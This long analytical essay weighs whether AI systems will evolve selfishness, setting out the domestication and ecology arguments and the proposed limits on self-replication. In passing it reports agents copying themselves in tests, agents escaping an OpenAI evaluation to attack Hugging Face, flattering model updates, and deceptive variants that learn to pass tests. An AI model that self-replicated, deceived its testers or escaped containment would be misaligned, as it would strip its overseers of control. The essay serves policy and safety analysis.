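In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They think Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. His first premise uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which also covers dog breeding. His second is true of blind selection, in which nobody decides who reproduces. Hendrycks ignores this difference because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that a population evolves either way, but argue that the difference matters a great deal for predicting what it will become.

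They support this with an idea from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Godfrey-Smith treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. He imagines a space in which each dimension measures one feature of an evolving population, such as:

- how accurately offspring inherit their parents' traits;
- whether small genetic changes usually have small effects on fitness;
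- whether individuals succeed because of their own traits or by luck;
- whether only some parts of the individual reproduce, as with eggs and sperm in animals.

Every population has a position in this Darwinian space. Paradigm cases, such as most animal populations, lie close together, and marginal cases lie further out. Most computer viruses are marginal because they multiply without mutating. Boudry and Friederich add further dimensions on which AI development differs from the paradigm:

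| Feature | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often planned, with some complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | Also from unrelated systems, including competitors' |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

The first two differences are not especially reassuring. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection has less effect when developers share improvements across lineages, but sharing can also spread a harmful trait faster. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated neighbours, which is one reason resistance is hard to contain. Planned changes can also alter a population faster than random ones. A population can thus be far from the Darwinian paradigm and still evolve quickly in a direction nobody wanted. The case against Hendrycks therefore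 depends mainly on the last row, which Boudry and Friederich also consider the most important dimension.

### AI as a domesticated species

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dog breeders have used this control to make many breeds meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. The dogs varied, inherited their temperaments and differed in reproductive success, so they met all of Lewontin's conditions, but selection favoured the opposite of selfishness.

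Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. They expect developers to try to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or a hunger for power. They don't claim that domesticated systems are safe. Some people have bred dogs to fight, and an army that selected AI systems for killing would also be domesticating them.

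Hendrycks argues, however, that competition can stop developers from choosing the traits they would prefer. Boudry and Friederich respond that some dangerous technologies have become safer under competition. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Some critics expected competition to make nuclear power more dangerous, but it became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced. Hendrycks accepts that technologies can become safer in this way.

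But aviation became safer because crashes are obvious and expensive for airlines. An AI system that slowly gained influence over its users might never cause an accident to investigate. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI has too many uses for regulators to list every way it could fail, and that engineers don't understand well how it works inside. They acknowledge that breeding without such understanding can go wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. But they see no reason why either difference from aviation would favour selfishness in particular.

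### Selecting for the ability that control depends on

In their April 2026 paper on evolvable AI, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept the distinction between breeding and blind selection but find the comparison with domestic animals too reassuring. According to a figure from the paper, reproduced in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders have selected animals for traits that don't affect people's control over the animals' reproduction. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, doesn't make them better at escaping. AI developers, however, select for cognitive capacity, and people can control other animals largely because people are more intelligent. AI systems with better benchmark scores might therefore be harder to control.

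Müller and colleagues add that an organism doesn't have to be more intelligent than another to exploit it. The rabies virus has no brain, but it has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects.

Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess programs for cognitive capacity for decades. The programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. He argues that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must either be programmed or evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection, and does not simply appear as capacity increases.

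Chess programs show that skill can increase without any loss of control, but skill at chess doesn't help a program copy itself or mislead its owner. The abilities that developers want in an agent, such as planning, programming and dealing with people, could help it do both. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world, and they report a widespread expectation that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that have one.

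The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Boudry asks whether a more capable system would want to escape control, while Müller and colleagues ask whether people could still control it. A system can become harder to control even if its goals don't change.

Developers might also program self-preservation into AI themselves, one feature at a time. *Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, argues that the people in charge of a powerful AI will give it dispositions that make it more likely to fulfil the purpose they set. For example, a company that wants an agent to finish a month-long job has good reasons to make it restart after a crash, protect its passwords and keep enough money to pay for computing. An agent with all of these features would be harder to stop.

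### The Price equation

The claim about linked traits can be made precise with an equation that George Price published in 1970. It gives the change in a population's average value of any trait *z* from one generation to the next:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*.

Here *w* is the number of copies that an individual leaves, Δ*z* is the difference between the individual and its copies, and a bar and E both mean an average over the population. The first term is the effect of selection. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second term is the effect of changes made during copying.

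Suppose two variants of an AI system are equally common, and controllability is the proportion of trials in which a system stops when an operator tells it to. The first variant stops in 90% of trials and the second in 70%. The second is more capable, so people copy it three times as often.

| | First variant | Second variant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability *z* | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
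| Copies *w* | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| *w* × *z* | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, or 1.5 − 2 × 0.80 = −0.1. Dividing by the average number of copies, 2, gives a change of −0.05, so average controllability falls from 0.80 to 0.75, although nobody selected against it. The second variant now makes up three-quarters of the population. Another round of copying would lower the average to 0.72, and further rounds would bring it closer to 0.70. It could fall below 0.70 only if new, less controllable variants appeared.

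Developers can counteract this by retraining the copies, which changes the second term. If every copy were 0.05 more controllable than its parent, the average would stay at 0.80. Developers and their customers can also consider controllability when choosing what to copy. Suppose the first variant has a capability of 1 and the second 3, and people copy systems in proportion to capability plus ten times controllability. Both variants then score 10, so selection favours neither.

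Selection for capability therefore erodes control only if more capable variants tend to be less controllable and if retraining and customers' preferences don't offset this. Boudry cites an argument by Will Rinehart that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, as newer models score higher on alignment tests. This shows at most that the total change has been positive. The effect of selection could still be negative but outweighed by retraining, in which case control would weaken if companies retrained less. The scores are also weaker evidence if models can recognise the tests.

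Open-weight models would be good for testing the claim because users publish many modified versions of them. Researchers would have to measure the controllability of many versions under conditions that the models can't distinguish from ordinary use. They would also have to count how many copies and further modifications people make of each version, and check whether these inherit its controllability. The comparison should cover versions available at the same time, because a trend over several years combines the effects of selection with those of everything else that developers have changed.

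Controllability is hard to measure because it depends partly on who is controlling the system and with what tools. Better monitoring could make the same system more controllable, and internet access could make it less so. Neither the July 2026 reply by Müller and colleagues nor Boudry's essays contain such measurements. The claim about linked traits is a plausible hypothesis, but nobody in the exchange has yet shown how strong the link is.

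### Many uncoordinated selectors

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who copies and changes them. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Selection also continues after the developer has finished. The developer may have selected for docility, but a platform may then favour versions that hold users' attention, and attackers may favour versions that are good at breaking into computers.

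Boudry replies that selection by many different people still counts as breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped crops and breeds without coordinating, and often without any conscious plan. Dog owners wanted different things, so dogs evolved in many directions. He expects that varied preferences will likewise make it less likely that AI systems all evolve into one selfish type. If criminals breed an AI for attacks, he would blame their intentions for the harm, just as he blames tobacco companies' profit motive for the addictiveness of cigarettes.

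Varied preferences make it less likely that every lineage becomes dangerous, but more likely that at least one does. Suppose 10,000 people modify an open-weight model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a version that is both dangerous and able to spread. On average, they would produce ten such versions, and the chance of producing none would be less than one in 20,000. Even if the breeder were to blame, people would still have to deal with the version that spread.

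People can also select for traits that none of them wants. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o made it excessively flattering, partly because it was trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which supports Boudry's view that companies correct such faults. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers, without the model having to do anything to preserve itself.

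### Whether deception requires selfishness

People can select against selfishness in AI only if they can detect it. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI agent might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfish aims. They reply that an agent with a reason to hide selfish aims must already be selfish, so the objection assumes the selfishness it should explain. They add that the process would count as Darwinian only if deception built up over many generations without provoking an effective response from the designers, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

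Charles Ofria's digital organisms are a counterexample to the first part of this reply, because they evolved to give misleading results in his tests though they had no aims to hide. Ofria eventually stopped this, so they are a weaker objection to the second part.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues write that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. They think this could help the systems gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation. Boudry responds that language models that appear to deceive are only imitating the deceptive people in their training text. A moth whose wings deceive predators leaves more descendants, which spreads the genes for those wings. In his view, a language model in use doesn't benefit in this way, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

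This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, in which he argued that deception lowers a model's fitness because companies retrain deceptive models. If companies retrain only the models they catch, successful deception does affect which behaviour survives, and the size of the effect depends on how often they miss it.

Boudry makes a stronger case when he warns against assuming that AI systems have goals like ours. Evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations, including a deep impulse to stay alive. The goals people program into machines are usually narrow and task-specific, and a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. One reader of his essay objected that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this period is getting longer. Working for longer gives an agent more opportunity to act on a survival instinct, though it will not necessarily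 cause the agent to acquire one.

### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

Both sides have so far treated people and AI as separate parties, but the biologist Paul Rainey considers a third possibility, in which a person and an AI system become parts of a single evolving unit. Similar mergers have happened before. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside other cells, and they can now reproduce only with those cells. Biologists call such a merger an evolutionary transition in individuality. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight major evolutionary transitions of any kind in nearly four billion years.

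For people and AI to make such a transition, Lewontin's three conditions would have to hold for pairs of one person and one AI system. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that outside circumstances can impose these conditions before the partners have evolved a way to reproduce together. He calls this ecological scaffolding.

In one laboratory experiment, researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria, which together looked yellow. Every 48 hours they picked the 30 wells closest to an equal mixture and used each to start two new ones. In a control experiment, they picked the wells at random. The green bacteria grew faster, and after 35 rounds they had taken over every well in the control. Where the researchers selected for yellow, both types survived. The bacteria had no way of cooperating,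 but selection among the wells outweighed the green cells' advantage within them.

The equivalent for humans might be a rule that everyone must carry an AI device and every child must receive one with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. An AI that helped its owner raise more children would then become more common along with the family. Rainey expects selection on the pairs to align the partners' interests and make them more dependent on each other, until they no longer needed the rule.

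Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). More recently, Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguished three routes:

- Large AI systems that don't reproduce could affect which people have the most children. This would change human evolution, but people and AI would still not reproduce as one unit.
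- AI lineages that reproduce and evolve by themselves could form partnerships with people. The partners' interests might conflict, so the partnership would need ways to punish or exclude cheats.
- Children could inherit AI systems from their parents as a regular part of growing up, so that the pair has descendants of its own.

Rainey calls these transitions "autogenic" because AI originated within the human lineage, unlike the bacteria that became mitochondria. He compares this origin with that of transmissible cancers, which began as cells of one animal and now spread between animals as separate lineages. A lineage that arises from within an organism can therefore come to harm it instead of cooperating with it.

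Present-day AI products hardly meet the inheritance condition. Companies send the same updates to millions of users, so a child's assistant may be as similar to a stranger's as to the parents'. Human generations are also slow. At 25 years each, the 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment would take almost 900 years, while companies now replace their models every few months. A government could introduce Rainey's rule quickly, but its evolutionary effects would take far longer to appear.

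A shared reproductive fate would give AI a stake in its human partner's survival, which is the opposite of the outcome Hendrycks fears. This arrangement might still be bad for people, because selection would favour pairs that left many descendants, whether or not the human partners were free or happy. Rainey is also concerned that someone could use such rules to manipulate others. A joint evolutionary unit would not necessarily be a single mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, published in September 2026, points out that people and AI could depend on each other without a new centre of control emerging.

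### How close AI is to reproducing without supervision

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems reproduced without human supervision and competed for survival and resources over many generations, they would probably evolve to seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off. Boudry finds it plausible that some AI will at some point escape human control and reproduce in the wild, through an accident or deliberate release. He supports banning the release of self-replicating agents, as do Müller and colleagues.

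Boudry and Friederich suggest that if people lost control of AI reproduction, very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection, just as people increasingly direct the evolution of crops and livestock. Such planning would prevent selfishness from evolving by accident, but it would protect people only if the plans took human interests into account. Systems that escaped might also keep some traits their breeders gave them. One reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely than wolves to be friendly to people. How long such traits lasted would depend on whether they helped the systems survive.

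The main disagreement is over how close AI is to this point. Hendrycks thinks competition between companies already amounts to natural selection. Boudry thinks AI has always been completely domesticated and that present techniques are not close to changing this. Müller and colleagues place AI between the two, with some systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, moving towards an ecosystem scenario.

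In their July reply, they cite experiments in which AI agents copied themselves, including the one by Palisade Research, as evidence that the threat is near. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it allows a transition to uncontrolled evolution. They describe Palisade's agents as making unauthorised copies of themselves, which is misleading because the researchers had prompted the agents to do it. Uncontrolled evolution would also require heritable differences between the copies.

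In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas AI never has. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people already knew how new animal diseases could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone had identified every route. He expects it to be just as hard to predict which escaped AI systems will cause trouble.

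The two sides also disagree about how to act under this uncertainty. Müller and colleagues want regulation now, because they think waiting for clearer evidence could mean acting only after a catastrophe. They invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also lead to deaths. He gives the example of governments that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more of them. He is more sympathetic to a narrower principle that applies only to irreversible catastrophes, but he doubts that experts in machine learning alone can judge whether AI systems would develop dangerous drives.

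## Proposed limits on evolving and self-replicating systems

A rule could hinder evolution among AI systems by restricting copying, heritable variation or the criterion that determines which variants multiply. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose all three: gating replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection to disfavor deceptive or uncontrollable systems.

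### Limits on copying

Müller and colleagues put control of copying first. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they want AI reproduction to stay under "absolute and complete" centralised human control, because any gap would favour systems that could get through it. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that a person would have to approve deployments and any attempt by a system to host itself. The paper also calls for licences, staged releases and audits.

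Escaped copies can die out under much weaker control, but preventing every escape would take something close to complete control.

A limit on self-replication would need to define reproduction, because every download of a model creates a copy. A company with a popular model runs it on thousands of processors, and ordinary software starts more copies when traffic rises and deletes them when it falls. If each copy needed a person's approval, the service would stop working. But a rule that exempted everything on a company's own machines would also exempt an agent that manages those machines and starts more copies of itself than the job requires, as some agents have done in tests. A workable rule would probably have to depend on whether the agent itself set up the copy and whether the machine's owner had agreed.

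The best-known rule on copying comes from a meeting of Chinese and Western AI scientists in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. The rule covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories.

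The rule limits what a system is able to do, even if it never does it. On a literal reading, the models in the Fudan experiments already broke the rule by December 2024, because they could copy themselves without human assistance. People had told them to do so, which counts as approval, but the rule requires assistance as well. A rule that limited only what systems actually do would allow such models to exist, but nobody could detect a breach until a copy was already running.

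The statement is not binding, although the signatories discussed it with senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. An earlier statement from the same dialogues dealt with enforcement. In CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the scientists ask governments to monitor large data centres and to require that any AI system that crosses a red line be terminated immediately, including all copies. A developer could do this with a model that runs only on its own servers, but could not be sure of terminating every copy of a model whose weights it had published, because nobody has a list of the copies.

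Unauthorised self-replication has since appeared on other lists of red lines, including one from the World Economic Forum (2025). Agreement on details is weaker. Loss of control is one of seven areas in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), but its specific red lines did not have the participants' full agreement. The fifth IDAIS meeting put cyberattacks and biological misuse first. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* mentions loss of control only among the broader challenges ahead.

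Outsiders might detect forbidden copying by noticing the resources it uses. Hintze expects that a current large model would be easy to detect if it spread covertly, because of its size, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Cloud companies could also check who is renting their processors. Neither method would reveal a small model on a home computer.

### Limits on heritable variation

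Exact copies can spread but can't evolve, so another approach is to control which changes pass from one version to the next. Müller and colleagues want developers to record and review the origin of merged models and adapters. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering its original weights.

Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records that also cover prompts, memories, tools, reward models and settings, and they want each variant of an agent to be signed and revocable. A digital signature works here because changing even one character of a file invalidates its signature. A hosting company could refuse to run any unsigned variant, and the developer could withdraw approval from a signed one that proved dangerous. However, these safeguards depend on the computer running the agent to check the signature. Someone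 who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can skip the check, and so can an agent that has taken control of a machine.

Frequent changes also make review difficult. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills, memory and subagents during one uninterrupted run, and can update its model at the same time. Reviewers could not read every variant if each rewrite counted as a new one, but counting the whole run as one variant would let the agent change a great deal without review.

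### Rana and Singh's evolvability assessment

To help regulators decide when such limits should apply, Rana and Singh suggest adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks. It would look for five properties in the whole system, including the software around the model:

1. The system can replicate or start new instances of itself autonomously.
2. Its prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist in later versions.
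3. It has ways to vary, such as rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or making new tools.
4. Something selects among the variants. This could be a benchmark, users' engagement, sales, or success at surviving or evading removal.
5. It can act on its surroundings through browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or institutions.

The decision to release a system would depend on fixed conditions. The system must not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. It must run in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, and independent software must log its high-risk actions. It must also pass shutdown tests, chosen in advance, that check whether it still accepts correction in unfamiliar situations.

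An auditor could check most of these conditions, which makes them clearly better than a test of whether a product belongs to an "ecosystem scenario". But Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds without giving any numbers. They do not say how many of the five properties are too many, or how strongly a system must show each one. OpenClaw, the agent that can change its own instructions, would probably show the second, third and fifth, and many ordinary products may soon do the same. Regulators could assess systems more precisely by measuring how many instances a system starts without approval, how much of a change survives in the next instance, and whether some variants multiply faster than others.

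The assessment has the advantage of not depending on how intelligent a system is. *Robot Evolution* argues that physical robots could do significant harm with only an animal's intelligence, especially if many of them worked together.

### Limits on the selection criterion

A rule can also change which systems succeed without restricting copying or variation. Müller and colleagues want routine tests for deception, so that deceptive systems are less likely to multiply. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) suggests that people could apply such a rule when allocating computing power. Even if AI systems design their successors, humans will at first decide which systems receive computing power, and therefore which lineages grow. Hendrycks discusses an "AI Leviathan", in which cooperative AI systems would hold selfish ones in check.

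Tests must catch a larger share of deceptive versions when deception leads to more copies. Suppose each round of testing removes a fraction *c* of deceptive versions, and those that pass receive *a* times as many copies as honest ones. Each round then multiplies the ratio of deceptive to honest versions by *a*(1 − *c*), so the ratio falls only if *c* is greater than 1 − 1/*a*. If deception doubles the number of copies, the tests must catch more than half of the deceptive versions. If it increases the number tenfold, they must catch more than 90%.

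The catch rate will probably fall over time. Descendants of versions that pass the test inherit the ability to pass, as happened with Ofria's digital organisms, so a test that catches 60% at first may catch far fewer later. A regulator who watched only the pass rate would see it rise and might think the rule was working. Someone would have to compare test results with behaviour in ordinary use to notice the failure.

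### Developers' frameworks

The companies that train the most capable models publish frameworks stating which model abilities would lead them to add safeguards. Three leading developers treated self-replication as more important in their first frameworks than in later ones.

| Developer | First framework | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: early signs of self-replication would trigger stronger safeguards | 2024: a checkpoint for autonomous abilities leads to more testing |
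| OpenAI | 2023: autonomy was a tracked category | 2025: autonomous replication is a research category |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: a critical level for models that could run copies of themselves on rented hardware | 2025: no separate level for replication |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards when a model reaches set levels in one of three tracked areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). For research categories, which include autonomous replication, the company only develops threat models and tests. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that autonomous replication could cause severe harm but does not yet meet the criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a tracked danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

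In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a company can't defend itself by preparing only for moves it can describe in detail, and says this is especially true of autonomous replication. Replication was also becoming easier to measure, since AISI published RepliBench in the same month as OpenAI's new framework. The companies' position is partly defensible because an agent needs other abilities, such as breaking into computers, to spread without permission, and the companies still track some of those abilities.

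Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had issued four more versions by July. The February announcement (Anthropic, 2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework", and Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), provides for risk reports with external review and has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry. Outside reviewers may catch problems the company misses, but without a pledge to pause, it is less clear what would happen if they did.

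After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. This could help prevent self-replication because an agent might copy itself during training, before anyone has decided whether to release it.

### The EU code of practice

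The European Union's AI Act is binding but does not ban self-replication. Its preamble names models that copy themselves as a possible systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists self-replication among the capabilities developers must consider, and loss of control among four risks they must always assess.

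The code also requires developers to send regulators a first report within five days of learning that a model's weights have left their control, including when the model itself has copied them out. A population of copies that doubled every day would grow 32-fold in five days, so the report would be more useful for investigation than for containment. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

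These safety duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across three rented servers in Palisade's test, may fall below that threshold. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. If Alibaba trained the model on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3-0.6B, the total would be about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The Commission can designate smaller models individually, but it would first have to identify which ones are a concern.

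### Containment in research

Thomas Ray could let programs evolve freely in the Tierra simulator because no real processor can run their code. Tierra's language also has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection, so no mutation can produce one. In the 1990s Ray extended Tierra to a network of volunteers' computers, where the programs could move between machines, but only inside copies of the simulator.

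Hintze's organisms are Python programs, which can normally do almost anything a computer allows, so his sandbox has to forbid dangerous actions one by one. An organism has no network access, can't start other processes, can write only to its own directory and can't read other organisms' directories. The read ban also prevented offspring from copying their parent's model file, which would have ruined the experiment. Safety in Hintze's study depends on the sandbox having no gaps, unlike in Tierra, where the organisms' language has no instructions for dangerous actions.

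The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded, proposed building limits into the replicators themselves. The main principle of its guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, which came out of a 1999 workshop, is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. To ensure this, a designer could make a device depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. To discourage evolution, the guidelines also recommend that any device carrying its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that a copying error scrambles the whole blueprint and the mutant can't work. No one has built a molecular replicator of this kind, so the guidelines remain untested.

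Companies that keep their models' weights on guarded servers have created a similar dependence, because an agent that uses such a model can't copy it to another machine. Open-weight models don't have this restriction.

Several commentators on the paper by Müller and colleagues have considered running evolving AI only in sandboxes. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) supports this but argues that it would probably not be enough, because a deceptive system might appear safe until people released it. Capable agents may also escape before release. In July 2026, agents escaped from an evaluation that OpenAI had meant to isolate and attacked Hugging Face. Decades of safe experiments with Tierra are weak evidence that sandboxes will hold such agents, because Tierra's organisms could not look for flaws in their simulator or act outside it.

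### The mirror bacteria precedent

Scientists have already asked one another not to build one kind of self-replicating system, the mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and that viruses and predators might be unable to attack them. The bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and might spread through people, animals and plants.

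The group concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It also asked funders not to support the work. Some of the signatories, including Adamala, had been interested in making mirror cells. The group did not ask for an end to research on individual mirror molecules, some of which may become useful drugs. Scientists have since disagreed about where to draw the line, including whether to build a mirror ribosome, the machinery a mirror cell would need to make proteins.

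The case of mirror bacteria shows that researchers can give up a replicator before anyone has made it, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The researchers involved thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and saw few benefits that safer methods couldn't provide. Building one would take several major advances by specialised laboratories, and funders could refuse to pay for that work. AI agents can already copy themselves in tests, using the same programming and administration skills that customers pay for. A similar agreement for AI could cover agents built to spread without permission, but it could hardly cover the skills themselves.

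### The precautionary argument

Müller and colleagues argue in their reply to Boudry that when the range of expert opinion includes the possible collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome in that range. The strongest part of this argument is irreversibility, because a government can repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary but may be unable to recall replicators that are already spreading.

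They also point out how badly experts can misjudge how close a breakthrough is. In Boudry's account, their paper ends with Lord Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction the same day. The story is a good reason to distrust confident denials, but people remember it partly because Rutherford was wrong. Many other predicted breakthroughs never came.

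Boudry objects that precaution ignores what people lose by going without a technology. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and that bans on Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, left tens of thousands of children stunted or blind. Similarly, Salib (2026) warns in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that if self-improving AI is an unimportant danger, concentrating on it could hold back innovation and research that would make AI safer, and distract people from more important dangers.

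These objections apply more to some rules than to others, because a rule's value depends on its cost and on how well it works. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that uncontrolled replicators cause an irreversible disaster, and that a badly enforced ban would prevent one in ten such disasters. The ban would then be worth a ten-thousandth of what the disaster would destroy. If the disaster destroyed the equivalent of one year of the world's economic output, roughly $110 trillion, the ban would be worth about $11 billion.

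A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would probably impose little burden, since hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to release one. Requiring central approval for every copy of every model could easily impose a larger burden, and it would affect researchers who study published models, including those who test them for safety. Planning for the worst case does not settle which rule to choose, because a critic can also imagine a catastrophe that more capable AI would have prevented.

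Boudry doubts the danger is near, but he and Müller and colleagues all support the narrower ban, on releasing self-replicating agents. The ban would do little to deter a criminal with an open-weight model and a rented processor, but it would give cloud companies and the police grounds to shut down the copies they found without waiting for the copies to do some other harm.
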